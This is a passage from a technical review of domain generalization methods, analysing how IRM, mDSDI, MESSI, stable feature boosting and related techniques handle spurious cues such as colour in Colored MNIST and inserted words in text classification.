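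### The 66.9% result

In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, IRMv1 averaged 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% on the reversed domain over ten runs. Its accuracy on the reversed domain is much closer to the greyscale network's 73.0% than to ERM's 17.1%, so the penalty removed most of the reliance on colour. Some reliance remained, since a network that used only shape would score the same in training as on the reversed domain. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 for each level of the network's output. The curves for the different domains nearly coincided, except for very confident predictions, where there were few images to learn from.

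Kamath and colleagues report that they tried random settings for IRMv1 and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and target domains, whereas they picked ERM's settings arbitrarily. The 66.9% therefore required target labels, which is a serious qualification. The figure is consistent with the 65.2% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got with oracle selection.

Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison using squared error, with 100 random settings and training splits for each method. IRMv1 had a clearly lower target loss than ERM overall. But the network that did best on IRMv1's training objective did notably worse on the target than a constant prediction. The penalty makes good networks more likely, but the training data alone are not enough to identify them.

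### What a single number cannot check

IRMv1 tests only the network's overall confidence in each domain, so a network can pass by being overconfident about some images and underconfident about others. Kamath and colleagues found a version of Colored MNIST where this happens. They flipped 10% of the labels instead of 25%, and set the colour flip rates to 0.2 and 0.25 in training, which makes shape the more reliable cue. The table gives the true probability of the label 1 for a high digit in each domain, followed by each method's prediction with unlimited data and squared error. The IRMv1 column shows the limit as λ grows.

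| | Real, 0.2 | Real, 0.25 | Real, target (0.9) | ERM | IRMv1 | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, red | 97.3% | 96.4% | 50.0% | 96.9% | 97.8% | 90% |
| High, green | 69.2% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 72.3% | 64.7% | 90% |

IRMv1's predictions are slightly too confident for red high digits and too cautious for green ones. In each training domain the two errors cancel exactly, so the penalty is zero. Its predictor relies more on colour than ERM's does. On the target domain, the squared loss (halved, as Kamath and colleagues define it) is 0.18 for true IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for IRMv1. More training domains would not help, because IRMv1 picks the same predictor for any number of domains with flip rates below 0.28. Raising λ increases the reliance on colour.

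All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in confidence. In the original Colored MNIST, with 25% label noise, the limit of IRMv1 coincides with true IRM. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on the modified data, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM. Still, the example has only two bits and differs from the original only in its rates, which suggests that success on Colored MNIST depends partly on the rates its creators chose.

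Finite data create the opposite problem. Even a stable cue varies a little between domains in a random sample, so no useful rule meets the invariance condition exactly. Kamath and colleagues changed the label noise in three domains from 25% to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, about as much as random sampling might, and made similarly small changes to the colour flip rates. Only a rule that gives every image the same prediction then had a penalty of exactly zero. So λ has to be large enough to exclude colour and small enough to tolerate noise in shape, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

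### Too few domains for the number of cues

Colored MNIST has one unstable cue and two training domains. With more unstable cues, a network can combine them so that their changes between domains cancel. Suppose a label is +1 or −1, and two cues each have noise of variance 1 and are centred on the following multiples of the label.

| | Cue A | Cue B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
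| Training domain 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Target | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each cue fails IRM's test on its own, but their sum passes and predicts about 98% of the training labels. In the target domain, the sum tends to predict the wrong label. Adding a third training domain in which both cues are centred on 1 times the label would make the sum fail the test, because it would be centred on 2 times the label there instead of 3 times, as in the other two.

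Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a general version. In their model, the stable and unstable cues are normally distributed around values that depend on the label, and the network sees a mixture of them. If the mixture and the representation are linear, IRM recovers the best stable predictor when there are more training domains than unstable cues. When there aren't, its solution uses unstable cues, and some predictor that uses *only* unstable cues has a lower training loss than the best stable one. Rosenfeld and colleagues also derived similar results for V-REx and other alternatives. They expect real data to have far more unstable cues than domains.

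The table above also shows how a false cue can go undetected among true ones, even without any clever combination of cues. If stroke thickness agreed with the label 80% of the time in both training domains of Colored MNIST and 20% of the time in the target, IRM would keep both thickness and shape. The best rule using both in training would follow thickness, so accuracy on the target would be 20%.

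How far a stable relation extends beyond the training domains depends on what one assumes about the domains. Kamath and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible inputs and the data distribution is an analytic (very smooth) function of one parameter, such as the flip rate, almost any two domains are enough to identify every stable predictor. If the function is only continuous, even infinitely many training domains may not be enough, because the pattern can change just outside their range.

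Two cues can also each have a fixed relation to the label while their joint relation to it changes from domain to domain, as in a case that Kamath and colleagues constructed. IRM then has to discard one cue, and it keeps the one with the lower training loss. In some of the other domains, however, that cue is informative less often, and its loss is higher than the discarded cue's would have been. A representation that is stable in every possible domain may therefore still be the wrong choice for the worst one.

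### When the network can tell the domains apart

IRM compares the domains only at values of the representation that occur in both. A network that can recognise the domain can avoid the comparison. As a constructed example, put a small white mark in the left corner of every image in the training domain with flip rate 0.2, and in the right corner of every image in the domain with flip rate 0.1. The network can now learn separate probabilities for each domain:

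- With the mark on the left, a red digit has the label 1 with probability 80%.
- With the mark on the right, it has the label 1 with probability 90%.

Both probabilities are correct, so the network's confidence matches its accuracy in each domain and IRMv1's penalty is zero. The full IRM condition does not exclude the network either, because the values 80% and 90% never occur in the same domain. Using shape as well lowers the network's loss to 0.346, compared with 0.562 for shape alone. Its IRMv1 objective is therefore lower than that of shape alone at every λ, but it is right only 10% of the time on the reversed domain.

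The original Colored MNIST avoids this problem for IRM because its domains are so alike, but that similarity leaves DANN almost no differences between them to remove. In the exclusive-or variant, colour predicts the domain well, but all four combinations of shape and colour occur in both domains, so the domains can still be compared.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a non-linear network can satisfy the penalised objective almost perfectly and behave like the best stable predictor on nearly all training data, yet behave like ERM on any domain far enough from the training ones. If the unstable cues reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. Kamath and colleagues explain that the example relies on training domains that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise them. Photographs and sketches also barely overlap, so this situation is more likely in practice than the one in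 Colored MNIST.

Requiring the representation to hide the domain would exclude the white marks, since they distinguish the domains. Without the marks, colour would fail IRM's test. The two conditions can therefore complement each other, but requiring both would again exclude correct rules such as "high and red".

### The cost of finding a combination

Even if the training domains contain enough information to identify the stable cues, finding them may take too much computation. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) constructed a family of problems to show this. Each example is a long list of numbers plus one extra number. The label depends on the list only through a weighted sum of a few entries, whose positions are unknown. The extra number is an unstable cue that correlates with the label to a different degree in each domain.

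Trying all possible sums would find the right one from a moderate amount of data. But Zhou and colleagues prove that any fast method for finding it would also solve a search problem they assume to be hard. They do not derive this assumption from established results, and they stress that the proof concerns the worst case, not typical datasets.

In this construction, the unstable cue is easy to spot because its correlation with the label visibly changes between domains. The difficulty is finding the right combination from the list. The list has the same distribution and the same relation to the label in every domain, so comparing domains does not help. This makes the construction relevant to labels that depend on several cues, since IRM's penalty addresses only the removal of the false cue and not the discovery of the true ones.

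Zhou and colleagues also ran simulations with 20 features, four of them stable, and four domains. Testing all 4,845 sets of four features needed up to 27 times less data than the best fast method. The difference between domains mattered more than the amount of data. When they raised their measure of this difference from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of stable features among those selected rose from 20%, the same as random picking, to 100%. In their theory, the required sample grows with the inverse square of this measure, so domains half as different need four times as much data.

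Their experiments on Colored MNIST are harder to interpret. IRM reached 94.5% accuracy on the new domain, far above the 75% that shape allows in the 2019 version, so the task must be different and easier. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of images for different gaps between the training domains' flip rates.

| Method | No gap | Gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54% | 76% |
| IRM | 61% | 84% |

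Zhou and colleagues conclude that IRM benefits from diverse domains, but ERM improved almost as much, by 22 points to IRM's 23. IRM also led by seven points with no gap, when the domains do not differ in the one respect that IRM could use to detect colour. Most of its advantage must therefore come from something else, perhaps a general effect of the penalty on how strongly the network fits its training data.

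### Three kinds of shortcut in text

A more favourable result comes from text classification. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested whether IRMv1's success depends on how an unstable cue comes about. They used a language model, DistilBERT, to turn each text into 768 numbers, left that model unchanged, and trained only a linear classifier on top. ERM and IRMv1 therefore had the same features and the same adjustable parameters. Each test had two training domains and a target in which the shortcut was always misleading. The shortcuts arose in three ways:

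- *From the label.* Inserted words matched the label 70% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, as colour does in Colored MNIST.
- *From a hidden common cause.* A hidden coin toss influenced both the label and the inserted words.
- *From selection.* The experimenters kept mostly texts in which some feature happened to match the label, again 70% and 90% of the time.

The table shows target accuracy with ERM and then with IRMv1. The news task has four classes and the others have two.

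| Source of the shortcut | Helpful book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRMv1 was better in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data like the training data it was worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points, because it gave up a cue that still works there. When Grunenwald and colleagues made the two training domains more alike, the benefit shrank, and it vanished when the domains were identical, as the theory predicts.

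These tests have one deliberate shortcut and two domains, which puts them on the easy side of Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold. Grunenwald and colleagues never combined the shortcuts, so the results do not show what happens when a text contains three of them with only two domains. The frozen language model also limits the network's ability to encode the domain.

They then tested less artificial cues. In a collection of biographies, they made gender match the typical gender of a profession 99% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, and reversed the association in the target domain. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRMv1. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are similar in other ways, it rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly worse than guessing.

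The last experiment shows a drawback of IRMv1 that the artificial shortcuts hide. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. With λ at 100, IRMv1 correctly classified 67.1% of reviews with a misleading name, compared with 57.4% for ERM. But on unmodified reviews it was less accurate than ERM, at 71.6% against 75.9%. Those reviews contain no inserted names, so the penalty must have weakened other useful cues too. With λ at 10, overall accuracy on the target was 74.5%, barely above ERM's 73.9%, and the network remained sensitive to the names.

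### Training against imagined domains

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, take a different approach and try to work out which new domains are plausible. They assume that a hidden factor u influences both the image and the label. Any prediction then combines two steps:

P(label | image) = sum over u of P(u | image) · P(label | image, u).

They assume that the last term is the same in every domain, while the inference about u may change. In Colored MNIST, the random label flip can serve as u, because it affects both the label and the colour. Given the digit and whether its label was flipped, the label is certain in every domain. However, the probability of a flip given the digit and its colour changes between domains. A high green digit has a flipped label with probability 57% in the training domain with colour flip rate 0.2, but 3.6% in the target domain.

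The training data do not reveal the two terms separately. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim therefore search over the possibilities using what they call a representation transplant, a linear change to a network's features that alters what they imply about u and leaves the rest alone. The method works as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, then freeze its features.
2. Search for a transplant that turns the training data into a new domain on which the current classifier does badly, while staying consistent with the real training domains.
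3. Add this imagined domain to a collection, and retrain the classifier to minimise its worst loss over the collection.
4. Repeat until the worst loss stops changing.

They tested it in DomainBed and chose its settings on the training domains. It scored 76.0% on the reversed-colour domain, where the 14 methods they compared it with scored between 9.8% and 10.5%. On the other two targets it scored 72.1% and 72.4%, about the same as ERM. It is the first method in these comparisons to avoid relying on the colour rule without using target data. Choosing settings on the training domains favours networks that rely on colour, so the method presumably produced few or no such networks.

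Jalaldoust and Bareinboim take the score to mean that the classifier settled on shape, but their plots suggest that it mostly uses shape and sometimes goes against colour. Many of the networks had error rates of about 35% to 42% on the training domains and 22% to 30% on the target, whereas a classifier that used only shape would be wrong 25% of the time in both. If a classifier overrode shape on a fifth of the images in which shape and colour agree, for example, it would be wrong on 37% of the training images and 22% of the target images.

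That would be a sensible response to imagined domains in which colour is reversed, and it works because the real target reverses colour too. With random colours, the same classifier would be wrong 30% of the time, more often than one that used shape alone. So the method may not have discarded colour altogether, but it did not learn from the target how to use it.

The method's guarantee requires that every transplanted image correspond to some possible image in the target, which nobody can check without target data. The method helped much less on photographs and drawings. It averaged 84.6% on PACS, below ERM's 85.5%, and 69.3% on OfficeHome, a set of everyday objects pictured in four styles, above ERM's 66.5%. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim attribute the weaker result on PACS to changes in drawing style, which may alter how an object's appearance relates to its label and so violate the assumption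 that this relation is fixed.

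## Training on shared and domain-specific cues together

Domain-adversarial training is meant to discard features that reveal the domain, and IRM is meant to discard features whose relation to the label changes between domains. Bui and colleagues argue that this can remove useful information. Their example is a digit too blurred to read but identifiable from its background. Their method, mDSDI (meta-Domain Specific-Domain Invariant), trains one part of the network to learn features that don't reveal the domain and another part to learn features that do, and the label classifier uses both.

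They call domain-agnostic representations "domain-invariant". A domain-specific representation has a different distribution in any two training domains, and neither definition involves the label.

### Two encoders and one classifier

mDSDI has an encoder Q for shared features and an encoder R for domain-specific ones. Its main training objective combines four losses:

1. One domain classifier predicts the domain from Q(x), and Q learns to defeat it, as in DANN.
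2. Another domain classifier predicts the domain from R(x), and R learns to help it.
3. A penalty, the size (L2 norm) of Cov(Q(x), R(x)), discourages the two encoders from learning the same features.
4. The label classifier F receives Q(x) and R(x) side by side, and all three networks learn to lower its cross-entropy.

Written like DANN's objective, this is

min over Q, R, F and d_R, max over d_Q, of L_label − λ₁ · L_domain(Q) + λ₂ · L_domain(R) + λ₃ · L_cov,

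where d_Q and d_R are the two domain classifiers.

A second step, meta-learning, adjusts only R and F. It divides the training domains into two groups, works out how one ordinary training step on the first group would change R and F, and measures the label loss of the changed network on the second group. It then adjusts the original R and F to lower that loss:

min over w of f(w − ∇f(w, first group), second group),

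where w stands for the parameters of R and F, and f is the label loss. The aim is to make the domain-specific features useful in domains other than the one they came from.

When both encoders contain good predictors of the label, the covariance penalty discourages the separation that the method is meant to produce. In Colored MNIST, shape and colour are correlated because both follow the label. With each cue coded as +1 or −1, their covariance in the pooled training data is 0.35, so the network would be penalised if Q contained shape and R contained colour. In their own experiments, though, Bui and colleagues found that the penalty improved accuracy.

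### Background-Colored-MNIST

Bui and colleagues built the Background-Colored-MNIST dataset to show that domain-specific cues can help. The digits are red in one training domain, green in another and blue in the third. The background colour depends on both the class and the domain, so within a domain it helps identify the digit. In the target domain the digits are orange, a colour absent from the training data, but the backgrounds match those of one training domain.

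Bui and colleagues then trained versions of the network with parts missing.

| Version | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shared cues only | 65.7% |
| Domain-specific cues only | 70.7% |
| Both, without meta-learning | 80.4% |
| Full mDSDI | 89.7% |

Using both kinds of cue added 9.7 points to the better of the single-cue results, and meta-learning added another 9.3.

The 65.7% in the first row is surprisingly low. Shape nearly determines the digit in ordinary MNIST, and Deng and colleagues' adversarial method scored 97.7% on white digits after training on coloured ones. If the digits in Background-Colored-MNIST are as legible, then the encoder Q did not learn shape well, perhaps because the new digit colour interfered. Some of the second encoder's benefit could then come from compensating for a weak first encoder rather than from adding information that shape lacks.

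Meta-learning may also train the features called "domain-specific" to use shape, which the domains share. Backgrounds differ between domains, so a background rule learned from the red and green domains should be of little use in the blue one. A training step that rewards success in the blue domain would therefore encourage R and F to use shape. But the full network relies heavily on backgrounds. In an appendix, Bui and colleagues acknowledge that domain-specific cues can do harm, and report that swapping a yellow background in the target domain reduced accuracy by 40%.

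### A theorem about the training domains

Bui and colleagues support the method with a theorem. They assume that images from one training domain contain some information ε about the label that images from another domain do not. They then prove that, in the first domain,

I(label-relevant features; Y) = I(domain-invariant features; Y) + ε.

A representation that keeps all the label-relevant features is therefore more informative than one that keeps only the invariant ones. This result nearly restates the assumption, and it describes only the training data. The theorem does not show that the extra features relate to the label in the same way in the target domain.

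In Colored MNIST, with shape as the invariant part, adding colour contributes 0.21 bits of information about the label in the training domain with flip rate 0.2, and 0.41 bits in the reversed target. The inequality therefore holds in both domains. But a classifier that learned "red means 1" in training will misinterpret colour in the target, where red usually means 0.

### When the colours reverse

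On DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, mDSDI scored 10.1% on the domain with flip rate 0.9, as Bui and colleagues report. ERM scored 10.0%.

One reason is that colour alone does not reveal the domain, so it is not domain-specific under their definition, and training does not push the encoder Q to leave it out. The other is that the label classifier learns to combine shape and colour using domains in which colour predicts the label correctly 80% or 90% of the time. This would happen even if the network separated the cues perfectly, with shape in Q and colour in R.

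Background-Colored-MNIST avoids this problem by design, since the target reuses a training domain's backgrounds with the same meaning. So the two datasets give opposite answers about whether to keep an unstable cue, and the choice depends on which kind of target one expects. Suppose that with probability r the new domain resembles the pooled training data, where following colour is right 85% of the time, and otherwise colour is reversed and right 10% of the time. Following colour then beats following shape on average if

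0.85r + 0.10(1 − r) > 0.75,

which requires r to be above about 87%. Someone who cares about the worst domain, as Arjovsky and colleagues do, would never follow colour here.

Keeping a separate classifier for each domain does not solve the problem either. In *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) train one encoder on all the domains and one classifier per training domain. For each test image, the method averages the classifiers' predictions, giving more weight to confident ones. They chose settings using target-domain data, which makes all the scores on the reversed domain higher than in the usual DomainBed comparison.

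| Method | Target: flip rate 0.1 | Target: flip rate 0.2 | Target: flip rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.8% | 72.9% | 28.7% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 72.5% | 58.5% |
| Separate classifiers | 86.7% | 80.6% | 43.1% |

When the reversed domain is the target, both training domains favour colour. For a high green digit, the best classifier for one training domain gives the label 1 a probability of 43%, and the best classifier for the other gives it 25%. Any weighted average of the two is below 50%, so the combined prediction follows colour, and perfectly trained classifiers would score 10%. The 43.1% accuracy must therefore come from networks that had not fully learned the colour rule. Selecting models on target data favours such networks.

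The scores on the first two targets look more encouraging, because a score above 75% requires correct use of colour. However, confidence weighting doesn't explain these scores. With flip rates of 0.2 and 0.9 in training, the more confident of two ideal classifiers always agrees with shape, so the method would score only 75% on the target with flip rate 0.1. The choice of settings probably helped here too. Sharing the encoder also mattered, since Zhang and colleagues averaged 70.1% over the three targets with a shared encoder and 64.8% with a separate encoder for each domain.

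Domain-specific features can also be learned so that the class prediction can avoid them. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) trains a CLIP model with one output for the domain and another for the class, and penalises correlation between them. Learning what is peculiar to a domain is meant to help the network ignore it more precisely, without losing the fine detail learned from its large original dataset. This resembles the first three parts of mDSDI, except that the class prediction is supposed to exclude the domain-specific features. The method would therefore face the same difficulty as DANN with a rule such as "high and red", whose correct answers are correlated with the domain.

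### Cues that only some domains share

A cue may also be reliable in several domains but not all. Nguyen and colleagues call this a subset-shared invariance, and their 2026 method, MESSI, is meant to preserve it. They start from class-conditional alignment, where each additional domain adds conditions the representation must meet. As domains are added, the maximum label information that a perfectly aligned representation can retain therefore stays the same or falls.

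They illustrate the possible loss with four domains, two cues and a label of +1 or −1. In domains 1 and 2, the first cue equals the label and the second is noise. In domains 3 and 4, the second cue equals the label and the first is noise. Neither cue has the same distribution within a class in all four domains, so alignment across all of them discards both. Alignment within each pair of domains keeps the cue that predicts the label in that pair.

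The example is less convincing if the network can combine the cues before alignment. Suppose the noise is also +1 or −1, with equal probability, so that an image doesn't show which pair of domains it came from. When the cues agree, both equal the label, but when they conflict, the image doesn't show which one is right. A feature can therefore hold everything the image shows about the label by giving the cues' common value when they agree and 0 when they conflict. This feature passes class-conditional alignment across all four domains, because the cues agree half the time in each. If the image does show which pair it came from, the network can pick the right cue and output the label, which also passes. As in the exclusive-or task, the loss comes from testing the cues separately.

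Aligning all the domains loses information when the label is easier to predict in some than in others, because the best predictions for a given class are then distributed differently across domains. Aligning only similar domains could help, if the network can identify which group of domains a new image belongs to.

MESSI leaves this to the router, which receives the image but not its domain and divides the work among six experts. For each expert and class, the method calculates what share of the class the router sends to the expert in each domain. It then aligns the expert's features for two domains more strongly if that share is large in both. With the published settings, the weight on a pair of domains ranges from 0.25 to 0.96, so there is some alignment even when the expert handles little of the class. Further penalties favour confident routing, use of all the experts, and different features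 for each expert.

Selective alignment and the router penalties depend on each other. On PACS, selective alignment without the penalties made no real difference. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the penalties and removed the alignment, accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 89.1% for a network with experts but none of the additions and 90.9% for the full method. The strength of alignment also matters. On one PACS split, accuracy peaked at 91.7% with an alignment weight of 0.01. With a weight of 10, accuracy on the target fell to 16.1%, even though a classifier identified the domain only 34.6% of the time, close to chance for three domains.

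### Rotated-Colored MNIST

To test what happens as domains are added, Nguyen and colleagues combined two differences between domains in one dataset:

1. They assigned the labels as in Colored MNIST, including the 25% label noise.
2. They gave each domain a rotation angle, in steps of 45 degrees, and a colour flip rate between 0 and 0.9, in steps of 0.1.
3. They rotated each image by its domain's angle and coloured it according to the final label and the flip rate.

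The target domain has upright digits and a flip rate of 0.5, so colour is useless there and the best possible accuracy is about 75%. The number of training domains rises from 3 to 17, while the total number of training images stays fixed. The table compares MESSI with CORAL at the weakest and strongest penalties tested.

| Training domains | CORAL, weak | CORAL, strong | MESSI |
|---|---|---|---|
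| 3 | 50.8% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| 5 | 50.8% | 50.8% | 57.1% |
| 7 | 68.5% | 60.0% | 74.0% |
| 9 | 72.0% | 64.9% | 75.3% |
| 11 | 70.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% |
| 13 | 71.0% | 66.2% | 74.1% |
| 15 | 70.2% | 62.8% | 75.0% |
| 17 | 69.4% | 59.8% | 73.5% |

MESSI reaches the ceiling with nine domains, and the 0.3 points above it are presumably sampling variation. By 17 domains, MESSI has lost 1.9 points, compared with 2.6 for weak CORAL.

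The theorem about shrinking information does not predict these declines. A feature that recognises the digit at any angle meets the class-conditional requirement for any number of domains, so an aligned representation can retain at least as much information as shape provides. Such a feature may be harder for a network to learn when there are more angles and fewer images of each.

Another possible explanation for the near-chance scores at the top of the table is that Nguyen and colleagues added the training domains in numerical order, starting with upright digits and the lowest flip rates. They describe drawing the domains at random, but a random set of three would often contain both low and high flip rates, which would make colour a poor predictor of the label. If the domains were added in order, colour would agree with the label in 90% of the training images with three domains, 80% with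 five, 67% with seven and 56% with nine. Accuracy rises sharply between five and seven domains, where colour would become less reliable than shape.

In that order, the first rotated digits would appear at or just before the eleventh domain, and by 17 domains they would make up nearly half of the training images. Since the target contains only upright digits, the rotated digits alone could lower accuracy slightly with any alignment method.

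MESSI's lead over weak CORAL, 3.3 points at nine domains and 4.1 at 17, is also hard to attribute to subset-shared cues. The comparison includes neither ERM nor the same network of experts without alignment. More importantly, only shape predicts the label in the target, and shape is equally reliable in every domain. The subset-shared cue is colour, whose relation to the label is similar in some domains and different in others, and keeping it can't improve accuracy when the target's colours are random. Nguyen and colleagues themselves warn that routing may add needless complexity when one representation suits all the domains. Testing whether MESSI uses subset-shared cues well would require a target in which such a cue still predicts the label, as the backgrounds do in Background-Colored-MNIST.

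## Relearning what colour means in a new domain

Discarding colour lowers the achievable accuracy on the reversed domain of Colored MNIST by 15 points. To gain those points without failing on other domains, a model has to learn how colour relates to the label in each new domain. It can learn this from unlabelled images if it already has a reliable way to predict the label.

Shape can be that guide. Shape and colour agree in a share 0.75 − 0.5p of the images, where p is the colour flip rate, and counting agreements requires no labels. In the target domain they agree in 30% of the images, so

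0.75 − 0.5p = 0.30, which gives p = 0.9.

This assumes that shape is still right 75% of the time. Someone who instead assumed that colour was still right 90% of the time would conclude from the same 30% that shape was now right only 25% of the time. Both explanations fit the unlabelled images perfectly, so the reason for trusting shape has to come from the training domains.

### Stable feature boosting

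*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* develops this idea into a general method, stable feature boosting (SFB). It makes three assumptions, stated here for shape and colour:

- *Stable:* the probability of the label given the shape is the same in every domain.
- *Informative:* shape says something about the label in the target domain.
- *Complementary:* shape and colour are independent once the label and the domain are known.

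During training, the network splits its representation into two parts. One classifier, shared by all domains, predicts the label from the first part. Each training domain also has its own classifier for the second part. The training objective sums the error of the shared classifier, the error of the combined prediction, a penalty for instability (usually IRM's) and a penalty for dependence between the two parts within a class. The Colored MNIST experiments omit the last penalty because the dataset already makes shape and colour independent within each class.

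In the target domain, the method keeps the shape predictor and learns a new colour predictor:

1. Calibrate the shape predictor on the training domains, so that predictions made with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time.
2. Use it to give each target image a *pseudo-label*, a provisional label drawn at random with the predicted probability.
3. Estimate how often the pseudo-labels are right in each class.
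4. Train a colour predictor on the pseudo-labels, using only the colour features.
5. Correct this predictor for the errors in the pseudo-labels.
6. Add the log-odds from shape and colour, and subtract the log-odds of the label when neither cue is known.

The fourth step leaves out shape because shape already predicts the pseudo-labels as well as anything can. A model trained on both cues could therefore give colour no weight and still reach the lowest possible loss.

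### Correcting for wrong pseudo-labels

Let ε₁ be the probability that an image with the label 1 gets the pseudo-label 1, and ε₀ the probability that an image with the label 0 gets the pseudo-label 0. In Colored MNIST, a high digit gets the pseudo-label 1 with probability 75%, whatever its true label. A pseudo-label is therefore right with probability

0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625,

and both ε₁ and ε₀ have this value. The method can calculate them without target labels. If f is the shape predictor's probability of the label 1, then ε₁ is the average of f² over the target images divided by the average of f. The corresponding ratio for 1 − f gives ε₀.

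Of 10,000 red digits from the target domain, where red usually means 0, only 1,000 have the label 1, and 625 of these get the right pseudo-label. Of the 9,000 with the label 0, 37.5%, or 3,375, wrongly get the pseudo-label 1. In total, 4,000 red digits have the pseudo-label 1, so the colour predictor learns that a red digit has the label 1 with probability 40%.

The general relation is

P(pseudo-label 1 | colour) = ε₁ · P(label 1 | colour) + (1 − ε₀) · (1 − P(label 1 | colour)).

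Complementarity justifies this step, because it means that pseudo-labels are equally accurate for red and green digits of the same class. Solving for the unknown probability gives the correction:

P(label 1 | colour) = (P(pseudo-label 1 | colour) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

For the red digits this is (0.40 + 0.625 − 1) / (0.625 + 0.625 − 1) = 0.025 / 0.25 = 0.10, the true share.

The last step combines the shape and colour cues. For a high red digit, shape gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the label 1 and colour gives 1 to 9, so the combined odds are 1 to 3 and the model predicts 0. For a high green digit, the combined odds are 27 to 1 in favour of 1. The predictions follow inverted colour for every digit. They are right 90% of the time, although the shape predictor that supplied the pseudo-labels is right only 75% of the time.

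Without the correction, colour would give a red digit odds of 2 to 3 for the label 1. Shape's odds of 3 to 1 would outweigh that, and accuracy would stay at 75%. Poor calibration can have the same effect. If the shape predictor's confidence were 85% but its accuracy only 75%, the correction would put the share of red digits with the label 1 at 21% instead of 10%. Shape's exaggerated odds would again outweigh colour's whenever the two disagreed.

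The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by ε₀ + ε₁ − 1, which is 0.25 here. The Colored MNIST experiments used batches of 2,048 target images, about half of them red. Using the shape predictor's probabilities directly instead of random draws reduces the noise, but the uncorrected 40% is still typically off by about 0.7 points and the corrected 10% by about 3. A weaker shape predictor would need more images, but in principle any predictor better than chance is enough. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proves that the combined predictor approaches the best possible one as the number of unlabelled images grows.

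### Results on Colored MNIST

On the reversed domain, the shape predictor scored 70.6% without adaptation and 88.1% with it, close to the 89.9% of a network trained on labelled target images. The next table shows how much each part of the method contributed, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 70.6% |
| Adaptation without correction or calibration | 78.0% |
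| With calibration only | 80.6% |
| With bias correction only | 83.4% |
| With both | 84.9% |
| With both, three rounds | 88.1% |
| With both, five rounds | 88.7% |
| True labels instead of pseudo-labels | 89.0% |

In the later rounds, the combined predictor provides more accurate pseudo-labels. The convergence proof does not cover these repeated rounds, but here they added almost four points. Adaptation helped even without the correction, which the calculation with two-valued cues does not predict. The real shape predictor probably has low confidence on some digits, so even weak evidence from colour can determine their predicted labels.

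The experimenters also varied the target domain's flip rate and compared SFB with ordinary pseudo-labelling, in which a network retrains all its layers on its own predictions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with five rounds for SFB.

| Flip rate | Best possible | ERM | ERM, pseudo-labels | IRM | IRM, pseudo-labels | SFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 88.5 | 90.0 | 70.3 | 89.4 | 90.5 |
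| 0.3 | 75 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 68.7 | 71.0 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 52.5 | 50.1 | 69.9 | 63.5 | 69.2 |
| 0.7 | 75 | 34.7 | 30.1 | 69.7 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 16.4 | 9.9 | 69.6 | 87.2 | 88.7 |

Ordinary pseudo-labelling reinforces whatever rule the network starts with. When the network starts from ERM, it learns to follow colour more closely, and accuracy on the reversed domain falls from 16.4% to 9.9%. When it starts from IRM, pseudo-labelling comes within two points of SFB on that domain, so most of the gain comes from having a stable starting point. SFB has a clearer advantage at a flip rate of 0.5, where colour is useless. It scores less than a point below IRM, while ordinary pseudo-labelling scores more than six points below.

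Although the adaptation used no target labels, they were needed to find the shape predictor. The experimenters chose its settings using labelled images from the target domain, as is common with Colored MNIST, and they acknowledge that they also used target accuracy to choose the range of settings. In DomainBed, IRM scored about 10% when its settings were chosen using the training domains. A predictor like that would produce pseudo-labels based on colour, and no correction that treats them as shape labels could recover the true labels.

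The method also works with stability penalties other than IRM. With V-REx, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 88.7%. With a penalty called CLOvE, it rose only from 67.0% to 77.0%, and results varied widely between runs.

In principle, SFB can also learn to use a cue that was missing from the training data. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* gives the example of a diabetes predictor based on age and genetics, whose predictions could serve as pseudo-labels for learning how newly available glucose measurements relate to diabetes.

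### When colour alone says nothing

The bias correction needs complementarity. Suppose that red and green are equally common, and that only high red digits have the label 1 in one task, while only high green digits do in another. In both tasks, half of the high digits and none of the low ones have the label 1, so shape has the same relation to the label. The unlabelled images are also the same, so a method that uses only these images and the relation between shape and label can't tell the tasks apart. The bias correction would wrongly ignore colour in both.

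The method does even worse on the exclusive-or task with evenly split colours, where pseudo-labels based on shape are right only half the time. This makes ε₀ + ε₁ − 1 zero, so the correction divides by zero. Even true target labels would not make the method work, because colour alone also predicts the label correctly only half the time.

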